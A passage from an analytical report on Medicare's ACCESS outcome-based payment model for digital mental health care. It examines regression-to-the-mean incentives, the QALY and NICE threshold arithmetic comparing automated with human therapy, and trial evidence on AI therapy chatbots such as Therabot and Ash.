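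*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

Suppose the average is 8 and the correlation is 0.6 (both figures are invented). A man who starts at 16 would then score about 13 on average without treatment. That drop is about 3 of the 5 points he needs, and chance variation would take some people like him past the target.

ACCESS compares each patient's score with their own earlier score, so it pays for this improvement as well as any that the treatment causes. If 40% of patients would have met their targets anyway, an ineffective program would earn $115.20 per patient. An ineffective therapist would earn the same but at a much higher cost, so the providers that spend the least on each patient gain the most from this weakness.

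The reporting rules make the problem somewhat worse. In behavioural health, an organisation may submit its final scores at any time from 180 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it. If it reports success early and the patient then deteriorates, the success still counts. This appears to let an organisation wait for a good score from a patient whose mood goes up and down.

Other rules make success harder. Patients who drop out or lose touch generally count as failures, and organisations can remove people only in limited circumstances. If many people abandon an app after a month, even a high success rate among those who stay might not bring the overall rate to 50%.

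A control group gives CMS a better way to find out whether the programme works. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten people who try to join a track to this group. They cannot enter that track for 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare care. If evaluators measure depression in both groups, they can separate the programme's effect from natural recovery and regression to the mean. The Request for Applications mentions claims, surveys and other data for the evaluation, but does not commit CMS to collecting PHQ-9 scores for the control group. Payment also does not depend on the comparison, so an organisation can earn the full amount for a treatment that later proves ineffective in the trial.

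Evaluators could also use Medicare's claims records to check whether ACCESS replaces human care, without asking anyone to fill in another questionnaire. If people offered ACCESS have fewer psychotherapy sessions than the control group, the programme is probably replacing some human care. If they have just as many, it is adding to that care or reaching people who had none.

### Who can work at this price

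By April 2026, Medicare had accepted more than 150 organisations, and most of them had not served Medicare patients before, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. PHTI argues that the low rates give these newcomers a strong incentive to rely on highly automated tools. It also says that the ban on other billing makes the current design unsuitable for traditional providers.

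Some traditional providers agree. Anh Kremer, an executive at Sagent Behavioral Health in Minnesota, had welcomed ACCESS as a way to bring primary care and mental health care closer together, but she changed her mind when the rates came out. "The economics just don't work," she said in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*. Some clinics may still manage at these rates, but the hourly arithmetic supports her view.

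Limbic, the company whose tools Kaiser Permanente was evaluating, markets the kind of service that fits the price. In *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, it offers cognitive behavioural therapy through scheduled telephone calls with an AI voice agent. The AI conducts the therapy conversation itself, and licensed clinicians supervise each patient's care.

Limbic offers to search the claims data of accountable care organisations (ACOs) for suitable patients and enrol them in their physician's name, with the physician's approval and "a patient opt-out window". CMS's rules require the organisation to obtain and document each patient's informed consent before enrolment, which is more than a chance to opt out.

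An ACO pays nothing for the service. CMS expects ACCESS payments to have no effect until the end of 2027 on the spending calculations that determine an ACO's savings, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Ordinary psychotherapy bills do count, so if an ACO sends a patient to an AI service and the patient sees a therapist less often as a result, the ACO's recorded costs fall by the full price of the missed sessions. From 2028 ACCESS payments will count too, but $180 a year is much less than the cost of a course of therapy.

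Under a pilot called TEMPO, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can choose not to enforce its usual authorisation requirements for certain digital devices used in ACCESS, so some products may enter the programme before they are authorised. Manufacturers must agree on how to limit risks and collect data, and patients must give additional consent. The FDA expected to select up to ten manufacturers in each of the four original clinical areas, including behavioural health, according to the National Law Review.

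### CMS's case for the programme

Sutton and Shiff (2025), who both hold senior posts at the agency, make its case in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*. They argue that digital tools can help people live with chronic illness, but that people in Original Medicare have had little access to them because Medicare had no good way to pay for them. Limbic says that 73% of providers in Medicare and Medicaid cannot take new patients. Limbic sells an alternative to those providers, but if its figure is even roughly right, many ACCESS patients would otherwise be waiting for a therapist or have given up looking.

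Participation is voluntary. Patients who join can leave or change organisation after 90 days, and they keep all their Medicare benefits, including the right to see any Medicare clinician. An organisation that attracts a patient from a competitor receives the first-year rate for that patient, which gives organisations some incentive to be the one patients prefer. CMS also plans to publish a directory of each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The directory will help patients compare symptom scores, but it won't show which organisations would give them a person to talk to.

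Sutton's example of the technology in Medical Economics (2026) is a blood pressure cuff linked to a nutrition app, which sends readings to the patient's doctor. The article describes such tools as extending the doctor-patient relationship rather than replacing it. That description fits the cuff, but it fits an AI therapist less well because in therapy the conversation is the treatment.

The strongest of these replies is that patients keep their other benefits. If the widower already has a therapist, he can keep seeing her after he enrolls, and Medicare will still pay her. The risk of substitution is greater for someone newly depressed whose doctor can offer an AI service this week or a therapist in three months. He may be better off taking the AI service. But if his symptoms ease, he may never see a therapist, and ACCESS does not measure whether he wanted to.

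### Expansion before the first results

CMS is already expanding the programme. On 15 September 2026 it announced four more tracks, due to begin in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition), tobacco cessation and substance use disorders (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). CMS will also extend the payment period for muscle and joint pain. In November it was sending letters to people on Medicare to explain ACCESS, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association.

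No final results for depression or anxiety exist yet. The first patients enrolled in July 2026, so under the reporting rules they cannot have final scores before January 2027, and their full year ends in July 2027. CMS decided to add addiction treatment, where a patient's trust in a particular person may matter a great deal, before it could know how the depression track had performed.

Other payers are also committing early. PHTI reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to align with an ACCESS-like structure by 2028. By then, the earliest patients will have completed one full year and part of a second in ACCESS. CMS is giving insurers a template contract, billing codes and the code for calculating payment cuts. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) describes officials as looking towards alignment across payers.

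Patients of those insurers may be less protected than people in Original Medicare. An ACCESS patient can still see a therapist because Medicare pays for therapy separately, at rates that ACCESS does not change. A private insurer could adopt the $180 contract and also cut its therapists' fees, as Aetna has done. Its members would then still have a right to therapy but would find it hard to get.

CMS can make ACCESS permanent if evaluators find that it improves quality without raising costs, or lowers costs without harming quality, and the agency's actuaries certify the finding. An AI service that matched usual care on symptoms and cost less would pass the second test. A loss of human contact would count as harm to quality only if the evaluators asked about it in their surveys.

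## How QALYs and cost-effectiveness thresholds treat a cheaper automated service

Under ACCESS, Medicare pays for a fall in a depression score without quantifying the health gain it represents. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund, explicitly converts the benefits of different treatments into one unit of health and compares the cost per unit with a ceiling. This lets it compare a migraine drug with a course of therapy when both draw on the same budget.

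Cost-effectiveness thresholds based on QALYs can favour an automated service over a human one that works better. For a payer with a fixed budget, that is often the right choice, because the savings pay for someone else's treatment. It is the wrong choice if the human service has large enough benefits that QALYs leave out. In some cases, benefits equivalent to two days of good health are enough.

### What a QALY measures

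A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Health economists give each state of health a utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They calculate QALYs by multiplying utility by years. A woman with depression who spends a year at a utility of 0.70 has 0.70 QALYs. If treatment raises her utility to 0.76 for that year, she gains 0.06 QALYs.

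NICE prefers to measure adults' utilities with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire with one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients describe their own health, and members of the public decide how much each problem matters. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Donna Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults and asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid particular health states. Somebody who considers ten years with severe anxiety and seven years in full health equally good gives that anxiety state a utility of 0.7. Each person valued ten states, and a statistical model estimated utilities for the rest of the 3,125 possible combinations of answers. The worst state had a utility of –0.567, meaning that it was valued as worse than death.

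Nobody in those interviews put a value on having a therapist who knows them, because the five questions do not describe it.

### How the better treatment can lose

Suppose a course of human therapy costs the NHS £700 and yields 0.060 QALYs over a year, compared with no treatment, while automated therapy costs £100 and yields 0.045 (all four figures are invented). The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of one option over another divided by the extra QALYs:

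(£700 − £100) / (0.060 − 0.045) = £600 / 0.015 = £40,000 per QALY

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest cost per QALY that a payer will normally accept. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the payer chooses the automated therapy, even though the therapist produces a third more QALYs.

This is because the NHS could spend the £600 on other patients. If it can produce a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, the £600 would buy them 0.020 QALYs, more than the 0.015 the woman loses. This reasoning depends on the threshold being close to what an extra QALY actually costs the NHS. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that a threshold set as a matter of policy may not be. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated from 2008 spending that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. At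 that price, £600 buys about 0.046 QALYs, which makes the case for the automated therapy much stronger.

Net monetary benefit gives the same answer in pounds. It is the value of an option's QALYs at the threshold *λ*, minus its cost:

*λQ* − *C*

At a threshold *λ* of £30,000 per QALY, the net monetary benefit, *λQ* − *C*, is £1,100 for human therapy and £1,250 for automated therapy, a difference of £150. Dividing by *λ* gives the net health benefit, *Q* − *C*/*λ*, which is 0.005 QALYs higher for automated therapy.

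A gap of 0.015 QALYs is about five and a half days of full health, which is hard to measure. If patients' QALYs over the year vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An error of just 0.005 QALYs could change the decision. If the true gap is 0.020, the human therapy costs exactly £30,000 per extra QALY, and if it is 0.010, the therapy costs £60,000 per extra QALY.

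### How much the relationship has to be worth

Let *R* be the relational benefit of human over automated therapy that the QALY estimates have missed, expressed in QALYs. Writing *h* for human and *a* for automated, the payer should keep human therapy if

*λ*(*Q*ₕ + *R*) − *C*ₕ ≥ *λQ*ₐ − *C*ₐ

which rearranges to

*R* ≥ (*C*ₕ − *C*ₐ)/*λ* − (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ)

In the example, *R* must be at least £600/£30,000 − 0.015, or 0.005 QALYs. That is slightly less than two days of full health, worth £150 at the threshold. If the woman would give up two healthy days in the year to talk to a person instead of a program, human therapy is the better purchase. For people who would rather use a program, *R* is negative.

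The required benefit changes with prices, effectiveness and the threshold:

| Change to the example | Cost per extra QALY of human therapy | *R* needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| None | £40,000 | 0.005 |
| Automated therapy becomes free | £46,700 | 0.008 |
| Human therapy rises 2% a year for ten years | £50,200 | 0.010 |
| The same rise, with the threshold also rising 2% a year | £50,200 | 0.006 |
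| Automated therapy becomes equally effective | No extra QALYs | 0.020 |
| Threshold of £20,000 | £40,000 | 0.015 |
| Threshold of £35,000 | £40,000 | 0.002 |

Further cuts in the price of software make little difference to whether a human therapist counts as cost-effective, because the software is already cheap. Rising pay for therapists matters more, and Baumol's cost disease makes it likely, but it does so mainly when the threshold doesn't rise at the same rate. NICE kept its standard range the same in cash terms from its foundation in 1999 until 2026. Over a period that long, a human service's cost per QALY can rise above the limit even if the service gets no worse.

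Better software has the largest effect. Once the automated therapy relieves depression as well as the therapist does, the relationship alone must be worth the full £600, or about a week of full health.

### Saving money at the cost of some health

In practice, the NHS usually has the therapist already, and the proposal is to switch to software. The automated therapy then saves £600 and loses 0.015 QALYs, or £40,000 saved for each QALY lost. The usual decision rule is reversed when a switch saves money but loses health, so a ratio above the threshold favours the software rather than showing that it is too expensive. NICE asks for net health benefits alongside the ratio, and notes that they are particularly informative for technologies that provide less health at lower cost. At the two values NICE uses, £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, the automated therapy has a net health benefit of 0.009 and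 0.002 QALYs respectively, compared with the therapist.

Some economists object to using the same threshold for QALYs lost as for QALYs gained. *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost-effectiveness in health care?* (Bernie O'Brien and colleagues, 2002) reviewed studies that compared what people would pay for a benefit with what they would have to receive to give it up. People required more to give up the benefit in every study, 1.9 to 6.4 times as much in the two studies of health care. The software saves £40,000 per QALY lost, so a payer that valued a lost QALY at more than 1.33 times a gained one would keep the therapist. At 1.9 times, the software would have to save £57,000 per QALY.

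Giving extra weight to losses is a problem because it makes the decision depend on which service a town already has. If two towns had identical patients, prices and results, but one used therapists and the other used software, the payer would keep the therapists in the first town and refuse to hire any in the second. Keeping the therapist also means a loss for the people who would have benefited from the £600, although nobody can identify them.

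For relational services, a better way to treat the same concern is to distinguish existing patients from new referrals. If the NHS moves a woman to an app after two years with one therapist, she loses a relationship, so *R* is larger for her than for a woman referred last week, who loses only the chance of one. A payer could therefore let existing patients finish with their therapists and apply the ordinary threshold to new referrals, without valuing all losses more than gains.

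### What the software is compared with

Compared with no treatment, the automated therapy costs about £2,200 per QALY and the human therapy about £11,700, so both look cost-effective. A payer that compared human therapy only with no treatment would fund it, but would reject it after adding the automated therapy to the comparison.

A third option changes the answer again. Suppose an app with brief support from a therapist costs £250 and yields 0.055 QALYs.

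| Option | Cost | QALYs | Cost per extra QALY over the option above | Net monetary benefit at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | £0 | 0 | – | £0 |
| Automated therapy | £100 | 0.045 | £2,200 | £1,250 |
| Automated therapy with support | £250 | 0.055 | £15,000 | £1,400 |
| Human therapy | £700 | 0.060 | £90,000 | £1,100 |

The supported app is the most cost-effective option, so some human contact remains. But the full course of human therapy now needs an uncounted benefit of 0.010 QALYs to beat it, twice as much as before. NICE requires this kind of step-by-step comparison of all the options, which it lists in a "scope" before the evaluation. A committee cannot choose the supported app if it is not in the scope.

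Waiting lists strongly favour the software. If the woman has to wait six months because the payer has too few therapists, the therapy is as good as before once it starts, but it can help her for only half of the first year. It then yields 0.030 QALYs in that year, still for £700. An app that she can start today yields 0.045 QALYs for £100, so it is both cheaper and more effective over the year.

NICE compares new options with established practice in the NHS, so software that fills a gap in care can also become the standard against which human care is judged. If the woman starts with the app and it keeps working, adding a therapist after six months would raise her utility by only a further 0.015 for half a year. That is a gain of 0.0075 QALYs for £700, or about £93,000 per QALY. A payer would get far better value by offering the therapist only to people the app hasn't helped, who have more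 to gain. The average figure would not show their larger gain unless the evaluation analysed them separately.

NICE also has a shorter procedure, called cost comparison, for technologies likely to provide similar or greater health benefits at similar or lower cost. It compares costs without calculating QALYs. If a committee accepted that an app and a therapist had "similar" health benefits, it would decide on the basis of the £600, and would give the relationship with the therapist no value unless it raised the issue separately.

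### What the estimate leaves out

The EQ-5D has no question about relationships. A trusted therapist can still improve a patient's score by making her less depressed or helping her get back to work, which comes under "usual activities". But two patients who give the same five answers have the same utility, even if only one of them has somebody to confide in. Other questionnaires cover relationships more fully, and NICE can accept them when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is unsuitable.

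NICE's standard method includes health effects on family carers where they are relevant. But up to 2022 only 25 technology appraisals, 4% of the topics published, had included carers' quality of life, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). Evaluations of treatments for very rare diseases included it in 65% of cases, which suggests that the data can be obtained when evaluators look for them. Even a small effect on a relative can decide the result of an evaluation. If a sensor replaces a widower's home visits and his daughter's utility falls by 0.01 for six months because she worries about him, she loses 0.005 QALYs, which the evaluation will probably miss.

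Economists use the term process utility for the value people place on how they receive care, apart from its effect on their health. It might include privacy, not having to travel, or having another person's undivided attention. NICE recognises that such features may affect health indirectly, and asks for the benefit to be valued if possible. Being known by a therapist could therefore count if it made the treatment work better, but would have no obvious place in the calculation if it only made the treatment kinder. NICE's examples are convenience and information for patients, and an app could do well on both.

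The result can also depend on how long a period the evaluation covers. The example counts only the first year. If half of the therapist's advantage lasted through a second year, it would add 0.0072 QALYs after NICE's annual discount of 3.5%, and the extra cost would fall from £40,000 to about £27,000 per QALY. The payer would then keep the therapist even without counting the relationship. NICE asks for a period long enough to capture every important difference between the options, but a trial may have stopped after a few months, so the economist has to guess what happened next. The guess could favour either option, since the benefits of human therapy may fade too.

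NICE counts a wider range of costs than most of the payers who use its advice. It includes spending by both the NHS and publicly funded social care, so if a council's sensor missed a fall, a hospital stay after that fall would count against the sensor.

### What loneliness costs in QALYs

Health questionnaires capture some of the value of a relationship. In *Health Utility Decrements Associated With Social Isolation and Loneliness*, Rizal, Mihalopoulos and colleagues (2026) analysed 53,108 responses from 21,965 Australians surveyed in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. They counted people as isolated if they lived alone and met friends or relatives less than once a week, and as lonely if they agreed fairly strongly that "I often feel very lonely". They measured utility with the SF-6D, a questionnaire that covers social functioning as well as pain, vitality and mental health.

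The analysis compared each person with the same person in other years, which removes the effect of anything fixed, such as upbringing or a gloomy temperament. After adjustment for illness, income and recent life events, utility was lower by:

- 0.020 when people were isolated but not lonely
- 0.061 when they were lonely but not isolated
- 0.102 when they were both

The figure for loneliness and isolation together is larger than the figures for each alone combined, so isolation may make loneliness worse. Among people aged 65 and over, loneliness alone had a smaller association (0.031), but the figure for both together was still 0.088.

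At 0.061 QALYs a year, one month of relief from loneliness provides about 0.005 QALYs, which equals the break-even benefit in the therapy example. An older person who is lonely but not isolated would need about two months of relief to gain as much. Twelve sessions with a therapist might achieve that for some people, and so might an app, but the survey has no data on either.

The size of these effects is uncertain. When Rizal and colleagues converted the same answers using British values instead of Australian ones, the loss for people who were both lonely and isolated shrank from 0.102 to 0.047, and the extra effect of the combination disappeared. Even 0.047 is not far below the loss of 0.063 to 0.066 that other Australian researchers attribute to depression. Illness may also cause loneliness and isolation, because people who become ill see less of their friends. But if loneliness does some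 of its harm by making people depressed, controlling for diagnosed depression and anxiety makes the estimate too low.

EQ-5D scores also fall with loneliness, although the questionnaire has no question about it. Rizal and colleagues cite a German study that used the EQ-5D and found a utility loss of 0.07 for loneliness and 0.04 for isolation. An earlier review, *The impact of loneliness and social isolation on health state utility values* (Majmudar, Mihalopoulos and colleagues, 2022), describes the EQ-5D's questions as mainly about physical health. Yet the only Chinese study in the review found EQ-5D utilities of 0.97 among the least lonely older people and 0.86 among the loneliest. Across all 19 papers in the review, the utility ranges for lonely and other people overlapped almost completely because the studies covered such different illnesses and used such different methods.

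### Counting the same benefit twice

These results show that adding a relational bonus to human therapy risks counting the same benefit twice. The Australian figures, by construction, cover the part of loneliness that a health questionnaire already detects. If a trial gave the EQ-5D to both groups and the therapist made patients less lonely, much of that benefit is already in the 0.060. Adding 0.061 for each year of relief would count it again. The same is true of a good therapeutic alliance that works by reducing symptoms.

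The correct addition is only what the questionnaire missed. If the relationship is worth *V* QALYs in total and the questionnaire captures a share *s* of that, then

*R* = (1 − *s*)*V*

If half of the relationship's value is already captured, the relationship has to be worth 0.010 QALYs in total to supply the missing 0.005. If nine tenths is captured, it has to be worth 0.050, which is most of what the therapy is worth. Nobody has a good estimate of *s* for therapy, and it surely varies between services. It is probably lower for a care worker's visits to a widower whose physical health will not improve than for a treatment aimed at depression.

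Adding the Australian estimates is sometimes legitimate. An evaluation without utility data from the trial may sort patients into "recovered" and "still depressed" and assign each group a standard utility. This method omits the therapist's effect on loneliness within each group, which a separate estimate could supply.

Other NHS services also have uncounted benefits, so a payer that counts relational value only for the service it might replace will protect that service too much. The £600 might pay for a district nurse whose patients look forward to seeing her. If every QALY produced elsewhere came with an extra tenth in relational value, the £600 would buy 0.022 instead of 0.020, and the therapist would need 0.007 to break even.

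### NICE's new threshold and health values

NICE's standard threshold rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The government announced the change in December 2025 alongside a trade deal between Britain and the United States. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025), it was the first formal increase since 1999. Ministers also gave themselves the power to set the threshold, which they regard as a decision for elected politicians. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government acknowledged fears of political interference, and of a net loss of health if the extra money comes out of other NHS services.

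Higher thresholds help options that cost more and work better, so the change should favour the therapist. In the example, it would cut the uncounted benefit she needs from 0.005 to 0.002 QALYs. But the increase covers only technology appraisals, which are mostly for medicines. NICE makes recommendations on talking therapies in its guidelines and assesses most digital products in its HealthTech programme. It proposed applying the higher range to all its guidance, but was still waiting for a government decision after the new range took effect for medicines.

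This puts human therapy at a disadvantage to drugs as well as to software. A medicine that yields 0.015 QALYs more than the app could cost up to £525 more and still pass at the top of the new range, while a therapist who produces the same improvement could cost only £450 more under the old range.

The second change affects how much an improvement counts. On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would replace its values from the 1990s with the utilities from Rowen's interviews, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body. This change does apply to guidelines. When NICE tested the new values on past appraisals, cancer drugs became more cost-effective. For medicines for other conditions that improved life without lengthening it, the extra QALYs fell by a median of 37% and the cost per QALY rose by 59%.

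Human therapy's advantage over the app would have to grow by a third, to 0.020 QALYs, to meet the £30,000 threshold. If the advantage instead shrank by 37%, human therapy would cost about £63,500 per extra QALY, and the uncounted benefit needed at £30,000 would double to more than 0.010 QALYs. That would be a rough guess, because the test covered only ten appraisals of this type, on conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and sleep apnoea, and none on depression. The new values give more weight to anxiety and depression than the old ones, which could help mental health treatment. But they also leave less distance between mild and moderate ill health, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains, and many people in talking therapy are in that range.

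### Why Medicare cannot set a threshold like this

American law prevents Medicare from adopting NICE's rule. Section 1182 of the Social Security Act, added by the Affordable Care Act in 2010, forbids the health secretary to use a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentive programmes in Medicare. The ban also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put a related limit on the evidence Medicare can use when negotiating drug prices.

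Congress was responding to the objection that a payer trying to maximize QALYs will put a lower value on saving the life of a disabled person. If a disability gives a man a utility of 0.6, ten more years of life yield six QALYs for him and ten for someone in full health. This objection has little force when the choice is between two treatments for depression that don't affect length of life.

Section 1182's ban on QALYs does not protect human therapy from a cheaper substitute. CMS set a price of $180 a year for ACCESS without calculating a QALY, and the ban does not stop private insurers from using QALYs for their commercial members.

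CMS's test for making ACCESS permanent is stricter than NICE's method in one respect, because it does not allow any harm to quality in return for savings. NICE's method allows a loss of 0.015 QALYs per patient if the software saves enough money. However, CMS's evaluators could easily miss a loss that small.

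## What trials show about automated and human therapy

In the QALY example, the therapist's advantage of 0.015 QALYs over the app was invented. In real trials, online therapy with human contact reduces symptoms slightly more on average than online therapy without it. The difference is larger for people with severe depression and hard to detect after six months. There is less evidence on generative AI, which researchers have mostly compared with a waiting list, a workbook or another chatbot. The evidence is therefore much better on whether it helps people who have no care than on whether it can replace a therapist.

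Nearly all of these trials measure symptoms. The closest that most of them come to a relational outcome is the therapeutic alliance.

### Does a good alliance cause recovery?

The alliance is the bond between patient and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Patients usually score it by rating statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy. A patient whose alliance score is one standard deviation above average therefore tends to have an outcome about 0.28 standard deviations better than average, or roughly a point and a half on the PHQ-9. Differences in alliance account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

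This correlation could arise even if the bond helped nobody. A patient who starts to feel better in the third week may credit her therapist and rate him more highly. Someone who gets on easily with other people may form a better bond and recover faster. Researchers cannot settle whether the bond helps by experiment, because they cannot assign patients to a good or a bad relationship. The correlation is higher when patients rate the alliance near the end of therapy (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). This pattern would appear if recovery improved the bond, although measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway.

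Other evidence suggests that the alliance between therapist and patient contributes to improvement. In 66 studies, researchers reported its correlation with outcomes both before and after adjusting for factors such as the patient's initial condition and early improvement. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Studies that follow patients from session to session find that symptoms tend to ease after the alliance improves. A meta-analysis described in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* found that the alliance and symptoms influence each other over the first seven sessions. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is harder to attribute to the patients.

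Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would do little to keep software from replacing therapists. Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same figure, 0.275, in 23 samples of patients treated by internet, email, video or phone, and people also form measurable alliances with chatbots. A typical statement on the alliance questionnaire is "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". A patient can agree with that about a program, and the questionnaire records only her belief. If the relationship has value in itself, as Pugh argues, it also matters whether anyone is actually concerned for her.

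### How much human contact online therapy needs

Researchers have studied the effect of removing human contact most thoroughly in an older kind of software, internet courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In guided courses, a person helps the patient with the material, often by written message, while unguided courses offer only automated and technical support. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials, in which the courses lasted nine weeks on average. Most of the guides were psychology students, graduates or trained lay people, and only five studies used licensed therapists.

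At the end of treatment, patients with a guide scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than patients without one (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4). At six and twelve months the analysis found no evidence of a difference, although only eight trials contributed data at each point.

The short-term benefit depended mainly on how depressed people were at the start. Karyotaki and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for four fictitious patients:

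| Patient | Starting PHQ-9 | Extra improvement with a guide (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single unemployed woman, 35 | 25 | 2.2 points (0.8 to 3.6) |
| Single employed woman, 41 | 14 | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) |
| Employed man in a relationship, 55 | 10 | 0.2 (–0.7 to 1.2) |
| Man in a relationship, 65 | 8 | –0.2 (–1.5 to 1.1) |

Among people who started with moderately severe depression, 55% of those with a guide halved their score, compared with 40% of those without. Patients with a guide also completed more of their sessions, averaging 76% compared with 54%. Dropout from the studies differed less, at 25% with a guide and 29% without.

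Across all levels of severity, 48% of guided patients and 37% of unguided patients halved their score. These rates are close to the 50% and 40% in the invented clinic example. With that example's $500 bonus for each success, guidance would earn the clinic an extra $55 per patient. That might cover the cost of a few messages from a psychology student, but it is less than the $80 cost of one therapy session.

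These trials compare a little human contact with none. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* describes a meta-analysis of 155 trials of CBT for depression, which found no significant difference in effect between a full course with a therapist and guided self-help. Together, the two analyses suggest that a payer can remove most of the therapist's hours from CBT with little measurable worsening of symptoms. Removing the remaining hours makes severely depressed people worse off, at least for a few months. However, the courses in these trials mostly followed fixed lessons, and a chatbot that can hold a conversation might provide some of what the guide did.

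### Therabot against a waiting list

Dartmouth College researchers ran the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

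The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. For anxiety, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight.

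The improvement on the waiting list matters to payers. Medicare's ACCESS model counts a 5-point fall in depression score as success, and the average person without Therabot improved by most of that amount in eight weeks. If the changes were normally distributed, about 45% of people on the waiting list would have met the target, compared with 69% of those using Therabot. An organisation with a 45% success rate would collect about $130 of Medicare's maximum of $144. This is only an illustration, because ACCESS patients are mostly older, may also have an anxiety target and have up to a year to improve. Around 27% of the people in the trial were also receiving other treatment, so the waiting list was not an untreated group.

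Participants gave Therabot an average alliance score of 3.59, similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. They rated its resemblance to a real therapist at 4.9 out of 7. They used it for about six hours in total, so they reported this bond after no more time than six ordinary sessions would take.

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, which is roughly one intervention for every four users. A payer that buys a chatbot without this supervision is buying a cheaper and possibly more dangerous service than the one in the trial.

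Heinz has since described using Therabot to supplement human care. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he imagines a patient leaving a therapy session with an assignment that the chatbot guides her through.

### A year with Ash

The longest study of an AI therapist has no control group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who used Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. The latest version of the study runs to September 2026 and covers up to twelve months of use.

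Ash users' depression scores had improved by 0.93 standard deviations after ten weeks, and by 0.98 after a year. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include natural recovery and cannot be compared directly with Therabot's. Using the standard deviation of the starting scores, the ten-week improvement is about 4.6 points, while people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks. Hull and colleagues answer that control groups in therapy trials typically improve by 16%. A fall of 4.6 points from the Ash users' starting average of 15.45 is about 30%. The two benchmarks lead to opposite conclusions about Ash, and only a control group drawn from the same people could show which is right.

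Even with natural recovery counted as a response, the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders. That figure covers only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it leaves out anyone who quit immediately. Almost everyone held a session in the first two weeks, but only 54% did in weeks seven to ten, and 35% at any time in the second half of the year.

The average alliance score after six weeks was 3.96, higher than Therabot's. People with a better alliance at week two had fewer symptoms of depression at week six, and the alliance accounted for 9% of the variation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), a randomised trial with distressed university students, those with a stronger alliance with the software also used it more and improved more.

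The figure for Ash is very close to the 8% for human therapists. Software may be able to form a bond that works much as a therapist's does, or alliance questionnaires may partly measure something the patient brings to any treatment, such as hope or willingness to make an effort. The second explanation would weaken the usual argument for human therapists as much as the argument for Ash.

### The trials of 2026

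The average effect of therapy chatbots is smaller than Therabot's results suggest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found an advantage over control groups of 0.40 standard deviations for depression, across ten studies, and almost none for anxiety, across eight. An analysis of 18 trials summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* found effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. That analysis describes the benefit for depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy over four to eight weeks. This is weak evidence that the two treatments are equally good, because the gains were measured against different control groups. The 18 trials compared chatbots with waiting lists, books, usual treatment and similar controls, and the analysis lists none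 that compared them with a therapist.

Several trials published in 2026 compare one kind of software with another:

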